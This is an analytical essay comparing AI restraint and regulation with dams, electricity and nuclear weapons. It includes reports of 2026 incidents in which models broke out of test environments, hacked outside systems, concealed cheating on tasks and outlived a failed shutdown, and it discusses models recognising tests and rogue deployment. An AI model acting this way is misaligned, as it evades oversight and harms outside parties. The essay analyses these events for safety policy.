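Sandberg reviewed a broader set of bans, from margarine to blinding lasers, and found much the same pattern. None of the bans he examined was completely effective, but bans can work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it or when one authority makes the decision. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap, easy to copy and in high demand. He adds that research and commerce are easier to restrain than the use of an existing technology, because scientists and companies depend on funding and reputation.

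### How often people hold back a valuable technology

Estimates of how often people have held back a profitable and strategically valuable technology for 20 years depend on the choice of reference class, and at least three choices are defensible.

Sandberg's examples include failed attempts to restrict technologies as well as successful ones. He discusses 15 technologies that somebody tried to restrict, not counting two old bans whose history he doubts, and he rates eight of the attempts as more successful. All eight restrictions are more than 20 years old. But this group includes margarine and digital tape recorders, which had no strategic value.

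Vermeer's comparison provides a narrower class, technologies with both civilian and military uses. He describes nuclear technology, the internet and encryption, three of his four technologies, this way. People developed and used all three, so none was held back. His omission of the fourth, genetic engineering, is hard to reconcile with the Soviet weapons program, but including it would not change the result.

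The third class counts countries instead of technologies. Maas reports that governments undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs. Ten states built a bomb, so 21 to 28 of the programs did not produce one.

| Reference class | Cases | Held back | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies that somebody tried to restrict | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Technologies with civilian and military uses | 3 | 0 | 0% |
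| National nuclear weapons programs | 31–38 | 21–28 | 68–74% |

Nuclear technology counts as a success in the first row, where Sandberg credits the limits on its spread, but as a failure in the second, where success means the world went without the technology. Counting those limits as a success would raise the second row's success rate from zero to a third. That row also has only three cases, and by the exact form of the rule of three, zero successes in three cases is consistent with a true rate as high as 63% (1 − 0.05^(1/3)).

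The right reference class depends on what people fear. The national programs are a reasonable guide to how many countries will build a dangerous kind of AI. But if a single dangerous system anywhere could cause a catastrophe, avoiding that risk would require every country and company able to build such a system to abstain. If there were five of them, each with an independent 70% chance of abstaining, the chance that all five abstained would be about 17% (0.7⁵).

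### Decisions that depend on each other

However, builders' decisions are unlikely to be independent, because each builder watches the others. In his March 2026 essay, Carlsmith analyzes the incentives AI developers would face rather than counting past cases. He argues that people are too quick to assume these incentives always favor a race.

In his example, a country sees a 50% risk of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% risk if its rival does, and a 10% risk if neither rushes. Suppose the country values a world order that it leads at 1, extinction at 0 and an order led by its rival at *v*, which is less than 1. If the rival rushes, winning the race is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.4*v*, so the country should rush. If the rival waits, rushing is still worth 0.5. Assuming that waiting then leads to an order valued halfway between the two, it is worth 0.9 × (1 +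 *v*)/2, which is more than 0.5 whenever *v* is above about 0.11.

Carlsmith's model is what game theorists call a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. Each side wants to wait if it expects the other to wait. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does. If the model is right, we should expect either widespread restraint or very little, and an average of past cases would be a poor guide to which.

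In the model, restraint also depends heavily on both sides believing in the danger. A government that put the risk of building first at 5% would value rushing at 0.95. Waiting would be worth at most (1 + *v*)/2, even if it removed all the risk, so the government would wait only if *v*, the value it places on its rival's order, were more than 0.9. Carlsmith accepts that someone who does not believe in the risk may rush regardless of what others do.

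Carlsmith also gives a reason to doubt that 20 years is the right test. Waiting leaves civilization exposed to other dangers, but he puts their existential risk at only about 0.1% a year. Another year of delay therefore improves civilization's chances if it cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points, and he thinks early safety research could easily do that for at least a few years. The recombinant DNA pause is a much better precedent for a short delay than for a 20-year one, although it covered a small field with little money at stake.

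Carlsmith borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Soares to illustrate the scale of effort that might be possible. In the Second World War, the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. This shows what frightened governments can do, but the enemy had already attacked many of the Allies. A government that restrains AI would be acting against a danger that many of its citizens do not yet believe in.

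### Whether the restrained technologies were worth having

Katja Grace, who also studied Szilard's campaign for secrecy, thinks restraint is ordinary. Her *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists valuable technologies that she believes people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including geoengineering and much medical research. One example is a US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She adds that economic pressure can be weak even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939.

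Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar case in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a supplement to their book. They point to American rules on drugs, housing and nuclear power, and to the licensing exams that every state requires for hairdressers. They think many of these rules are excessive, but take them as proof that people can impede technology when they choose to.

These examples show that useful technologies do not always spread quickly, but many involve only mild restraint. A licensing exam limits who may cut hair but does not stop anyone from inventing a better way to cut it. The strep A ban was much stricter, but how much harm it did is uncertain. Nearly two decades after it ended, regulators had still not licensed a vaccine, so the scientific problem may have been as great an obstacle as the ban. Most deaths from strep A were also in poorer countries, where a vaccine would have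 earned its maker little.

Skeptics reply that people mostly give up technologies they do not much want or can easily replace. Cloning had few customers, and biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Manufacturers found substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Encryption was valuable and had no good substitute, and controls on it collapsed. One reply to *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that regulating AI will be harder than regulating nuclear power, because politicians will be less willing to support strict rules when a company can train and release a model within a year and probably recover its costs a few years later.

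This objection is strong, but it can become circular, because restraint also makes a technology look less valuable. AI Impacts points out that builders usually learn to cut costs by building more, so limits on use keep a technology expensive. Geoengineering experiments could provide evidence that the method is safe, but opponents object to them because nobody has shown that it is. A fair test would use how valuable people thought a technology was before they decided to give it up. Nuclear weapons are a good example of restraint by that test, since many governments wanted them and still stopped pursuing them, although some had an ally's protection as a substitute.

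Some skeptics defend a broader claim, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture," which Sandberg discusses. According to the conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide, unless research effectively stops. The conjecture has no deadline, so a 20-year delay cannot refute it, and it is compatible with a delay long enough to make a technology safer.

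The evidence is good enough to show that restraint is possible. But none of these collections contains an undisputed case in which the whole world went 20 years without a technology that was cheap to copy, quickly profitable and useful to armies. There are too few technologies of that kind for the absence to prove much, but a long global ban on AI would have no clear precedent.

Grace argues that a superintelligence that would probably destroy its owner is worthless, so no economic force should push anyone to build it knowingly. This is a good answer to the charge that people give up only worthless technologies, but developers would have to recognize the danger before they reached it. Maas observes that past restraint was easier when a project took a long time and had no profitable products along the way. AI companies can sell each model they build, so they would have to stop while the next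 one still looked profitable.

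## How AI systems differ from dams, electrical grids and bombs

Most comparisons between AI and older technologies were made before 2026, a year in which AI changed a great deal. That year, models under test got into real computer systems several times, and outside reviewers published the first detailed assessments of an AI company's progress and risks. Readers can now use this evidence to check the comparisons one feature at a time.

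### Incidents and a pause

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered outside organizations' systems without permission three times during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case. The same outside partner built the tests in all four cases. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the internet.

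Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a fourth case, from January, which staff found only in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

OpenAI had a similar incident in July. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin) reports that a swarm of the company's agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks, concealed what they were doing and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave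 a second reason for caution, early evidence that the company's coming model Astra might reach the level of hacking ability classed as "Critical" in OpenAI's safety rules.

On September 20 another OpenAI research model got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company now trains these models without live internet access and can stop a job's output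 within 35 seconds of an order.

### Range of uses

AI resembles electricity most in its range of uses. The same model can draft a contract, find a fault in a program and help a chemist design a drug, whereas a warhead has one purpose and a dam has a few. A ban on AI would therefore prevent far more beneficial uses than a ban on a weapon would.

Electricity is a worse guide to where the rules should apply. It poses much the same dangers, shock and fire, wherever people use it, so one wiring code can cover a house and a hospital. But the dangers of AI vary with the task. Martin mentions an Anthropic report on users who tried to get Claude's help with research that could aid in building biological weapons. That danger has little in common with a break-in at a software company.

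The incidents also happened during training and testing, not in any customer's product, so the product-by-product rules that The Spectator Australia favors would not have covered them.

### Hazards that people can copy

A dam threatens the valley below it and has a fixed location that inspectors know, whereas an open-weight model is a file that may be stored on any number of computers. After the 1971 earthquake, California's engineers could list 59 vulnerable dams and work through them, but nobody could list all the computers that hold a popular open-weight model.

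The nuclear comparison is also weak here, because inspectors may notice that plutonium is missing from a stockpile, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. Encryption software is a closer match. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls have been far less effective for software and data than for physical goods.

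The developer of a closed model can switch it off, much as New York darkened its arc lamps in 1889, because customers reach the model through data centers the developer controls. By late June 2026, when Sherman was writing, Anthropic had cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The comparison with a central power station is therefore fair for a closed model, as long as nobody steals or publishes its parameters. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that public models trail the best ones by a few months at most, switching off a closed model gains no more time than that.

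### Failures that copies share

Suppose 1,000 dams each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a year, for unrelated reasons. On average one fails each year, and ten or more would fail in the same year only about once in nine million years. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one AI model share a flaw that has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of being triggered in all of them. The average is still one failure a year, but all 1,000 copies fail together, on average once in 1,000 years. On an F–N curve, the second risk lies much further toward the large accidents, where dam engineers set their strictest limits.

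Dam failures are not fully independent, since one storm destroyed dozens of South Carolina's dams. AI failures are not fully shared either, because copies of a model receive different tasks and respond partly at random. Anthropic's four incidents shared a cause, one partner's faulty tests, but they occurred among a very large number of runs.

When many customers share a closed model, they also benefit because its developer can correct a flaw for all of them at once, whereas engineers have to repair each dam separately. With an open-weight model, each user has to install the correction, and someone who wants the flaw can keep using the uncorrected version.

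A flaw in an AI model that a million businesses use could affect all of them at once. This makes the nuclear comparison more apt, because a single launch could lead to many others, and nuclear planners have long worried about one failure leading to more. Insurers handled electrical fires well because buildings mostly burned one at a time, so their experience is a poor guide to flaws in a widely used model.

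### Calculating a safety margin

AI developers have no equivalent of the factor of safety that engineers calculate for a dam. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did so well that METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities without harder tasks. An engineer who ran out of weights before a beam bent would likewise not know how much the beam could hold. METR still judged, partly from other evidence, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

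Besides what an AI system can do, an engineer would need to know what it might try to do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. OpenAI is working toward safety cases, the structured arguments from evidence that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, since each new level of ability brings new complexity.

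Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how closely a developer can currently match a dam engineer's analysis. It lists ways that things could go wrong and makes a claim about each, but its headline claims are in words rather than numbers. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment, and "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the models did.

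Words like these are too imprecise to show whether a risk meets the limits that dam engineers use. US intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for a chance of 5 to 20%. If Anthropic meant the bottom of that range, and if 1 in 100 such models would do catastrophic harm in a year, the chance of such harm in a year would be 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. That is 50 times the Australian limit for a dam whose failure could kill 100 people. Anthropic may well have a much smaller chance in mind, but testing cannot yet show that it is small enough.

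Reviewers have mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but faulted its evidence. In May, METR (2026) accepted the February report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but found that the report did not adequately establish it. One problem was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no." In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." If the low risk depends mainly on limited abilities, the margin of safety shrinks with each more capable model unless the safeguards also improve.

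Counting past AI accidents does not help much yet, because researchers have not agreed on what to divide the count by. Dam engineers settled long ago on the dam-year, which is one dam in operation for one year. Four AI incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million. Anthropic's first scan picked out only 9.2 million of those transcripts for closer review, and dividing by that number makes the rate about 50 times as high. The proper denominator is the number of runs in which a model could have reached a real target, which is smaller still.

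This feature weakens the comparison with modern dams and wiring. The comparison works better for dams built before Terzaghi's soil mechanics, when builders relied on judgment. It also works better for nuclear deterrence, since nobody has been able to calculate the yearly chance of a nuclear war.

### Whether thresholds can work as they do for dams

A committee sets the Australian limits by deciding how often society should tolerate an accident of a given size, and engineers estimate how often a particular dam would cause one. A government could set limits for AI now, although it would probably want a much lower limit for a worldwide catastrophe than for a flooded valley. However, nobody can yet estimate how often a particular AI system would cause an accident of a given size.

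AI companies have instead set thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers hacking, and one of Anthropic's thresholds covers how much AI speeds up AI research. Dam regulators use similar thresholds. California supervises dams based on their size, and federal officials class a dam as high-hazard if people live below it, whatever its condition. These thresholds help inspectors decide where to look, but they do not show that a dam is safe. AI thresholds can reasonably serve the same purpose, as long as crossing one leads to an inspection that somebody knows how to carry out.

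It is hard to tell whether even these thresholds have been crossed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

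Dam engineers ask for a factor of safety well above 1 because an estimate of strength can be wrong. An AI company could leave a similar margin by acting before its estimate of acceleration reaches two. METR's estimate of the acceleration in one benchmark index was 1.9, with a 95% interval that reached 2.8, about one and a half times the estimate. With errors that large, a company that wanted to be confident of staying below two would have to act when its estimate reached about 1.4.

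OpenAI proposed on November 30 that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) says the company left open the exact threshold and how to pass it. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. Even a better measure of capability would not show whether the safeguards are adequate, just as the depth of a reservoir does not show how strong the dam is.

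### Systems that act on their own

AI agents choose their own steps toward a goal, whereas water and current follow physical laws and a warhead does nothing until people or their machines set it off. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the spring of 2026. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge.

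People disagree about how much of the blame for the 2026 incidents belongs to the models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reprints complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, including one about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration." Anthropic later retreated from this position. In its September assessment, it judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems around them were real, though it found no attempt at concealment.

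The misconfiguration resembles a gate that someone left open, and fixing such errors is ordinary engineering. But the model ignored evidence, which water running through an open gate cannot do. A dam engineer can work out where water will go from the shape of the ground, while a tester has to guess which of many routes a model will try. The OpenAI model in September found one that the company had missed.

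The difference also affects inspection, because an AI model may behave better when it recognizes a test, which a dam cannot do. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own analysis that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their hidden abilities may be stronger than it believes. Cotra adds that training may have taught models only to do well on alignment tests. Nuclear inspectors have more experience with this problem than dam inspectors because they deal with governments that may be hiding something, as Iraq did in the 1980s. Their practice of looking for traces that a government did not choose to show them, such as dust, is worth copying for AI, even though warheads and language models are very different.

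### Speed of improvement and adoption

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a speedup factor of 1.3 or 3, and that its estimate from the benchmark index fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

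Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case. The published evidence makes some acceleration likely, but the actual speedup could be well above or below a doubling.

In a longer series, METR estimates how long a person would need to do the programming tasks that models can complete. Understanding AI lists 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling about every 4.7 months.

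When AI systems improve this quickly, inspections go out of date sooner. METR's November review of the risk report covered models as they stood on July 15, 113 days earlier. If progress had doubled in speed, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' progress at the old rate in those 113 days. At that speed, a committee that revised a code every three years would face six years' worth of progress at the old rate between editions, far faster change than the engineers who wrote boiler and wiring codes ever had to keep up with.

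AI is also reaching users much faster than electricity reached factories. ChatGPT is four years old, and more than a billion people use AI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. AI has spread faster than electricity largely because customers already own the phones and computers they need to use it.

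The nuclear analogy fits better on speed of development. Physicists built a working bomb less than seven years after the discovery of fission, and governments had to design controls for a weapon that already existed.

### Ownership

Governments built the bomb and still own every warhead. Private companies own the most capable AI models, as they owned New York's lighting wires and the Buffalo Creek dam. In asking why AI should be treated differently from nuclear weapons, Reich assumes that governments could take over ownership of these models. They would have to take them from companies whose shareholders expect a return, a problem nobody faced with the bomb in 1946.

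Martin calls the result a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. He adds that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output next year, so a slowdown would hurt far more people than the owners. OpenAI has stopped work twice without waiting for its rivals, which is evidence against the bleakest version of the dilemma, in which no company ever pauses alone. But one pause lasted two weeks and the other 11 days. Calvin complains that Anthropic has dropped its promise to slow or stop on its own if it cannot show that its models are safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary flexibility.

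The owners of the Edenville dam could not pay for repairs, but AI companies like Anthropic are less likely to have that problem. Anthropic's deals for computing power total $500 billion, according to Calvin's list, and a regulator can reasonably expect a company of that size to pay for thorough testing.

Because AI developers are privately owned, one government can also regulate them without a treaty, under ordinary domestic law, as with dam owners and lighting companies. But it cannot bind companies abroad. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who said that getting companies and countries to slow down together could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

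### Whether the incidents are working as dam disasters did

The incidents of 2026 do not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well. They were sudden, but there is no sign that they killed anyone, and the public did not learn of them at the same time as the people in charge. Anthropic took seven months to discover its January incident. The incidents more closely resemble the near-collapse of the Lower San Fernando Dam in 1971.

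Even so, the political response was quick. On September 29, two months after Anthropic's first disclosure, several companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

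These commitments repeat two weaknesses from earlier cases. The companies will hire their own auditors, as Vale did before the Brumadinho collapse. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors start. Congress made a similar mistake when it passed a vague steamboat law in 1838.

The terms of METR's work suggest how much such details matter. For a summary of its tests of Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, had access to the model for ten business days, and let the company review and edit the text. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it made no redactions. According to a Japanese news report, *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-like access* (Akinai, 2026), the company then gave six METR staff nearly the same access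 as its own risk assessors and no longer has a veto over publication of their risk analysis.

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last point is the most serious, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Unlike Vale's auditor, METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and it has published conclusions that the company would rather have avoided. Its reviews show that a determined outsider can find real faults under poor terms, but they don't show that a commercial auditor would.

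Congress has been slower to act. In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three major proposals, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
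| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most measures would take 18 months to start |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to California's 1929 dam law, which required state approval, but a rule about release would not have covered the incidents that happened during training and testing, while evaluators inside the companies might have covered them. An 18-month delay would have been quick for a dam law, but it is longer than the period over which METR measured Anthropic's acceleration.

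It is also uncertain how much of this response the incidents caused. Martin attributes much of it to the incidents, evidence of misuse and growing familiarity with AI, but the most immediate cause he names is Amodei's September essay. Warnings from Anthropic's own researchers came out in the same weeks. The incidents have probably helped advance existing proposals, as several dam disasters did. Such proposals can then easily stall, as they did after the Edenville collapse, which also killed nobody.

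### Replies to the differences

Someone who compares AI with dams can accept most of these differences and keep the main lesson. An auditor who depends on the company for the next contract has the same reason to approve a language model as a dam built from mine waste. The argument requires only that AI auditors be in a similar position, which can be seen in the White House commitments. This reply does not defend arguments that rely on the physics of dams, such as the expectation that a dam found sound can go a year without another inspection.

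Defenders of the electricity comparison can answer that companies may still take years to reorganize their work around AI, however quickly they buy it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. In a separate METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR gives reasons to doubt estimates of that size. The comparison may therefore still describe how AI changes ordinary businesses, but it is much less useful for attackers and for AI companies, which have already reorganized their research around the technology.

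The nuclear comparison is strongest on hardware, because the most capable models still depend on scarce chips in big data centers. OpenAI could pause its strongest models because it controlled the computers they ran on. But METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so a limit on chips for training would have missed much of the recent progress. It would still have some effect, because AI systems that help with research also need chips to run, and a broader limit could cover that use too.

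The table compares each feature of AI with the three source cases.

| AI in late 2026 | Dams | Electricity | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide range of uses | Different | Similar | Different |
| Anyone can copy an open-weight model | Different, since a dam stays in its valley | Different, since harm stays near the wires | Partly similar, since designs can leak but material cannot multiply |
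| Copies share flaws | Partly similar when one storm hits many dams | Mostly different for fires and shocks | Partly similar, since one launch can lead to others |
| No calculated safety margin | Similar only to early dams | Similar only to early wiring | Similar, since nobody can calculate the chance of war |
| Acts on its own | Different | Different | Different, though inspectors do face governments that hide things |
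| Very fast improvement and adoption | Different | Different in speed, partly similar in how slowly businesses reorganize | Similar to the 1940s in speed of development |
| A few private owners | Partly similar | Similar to the early lighting companies | Different |
| Depends on large, concentrated hardware | Similar | Similar to central power stations | Similar to enrichment plants |
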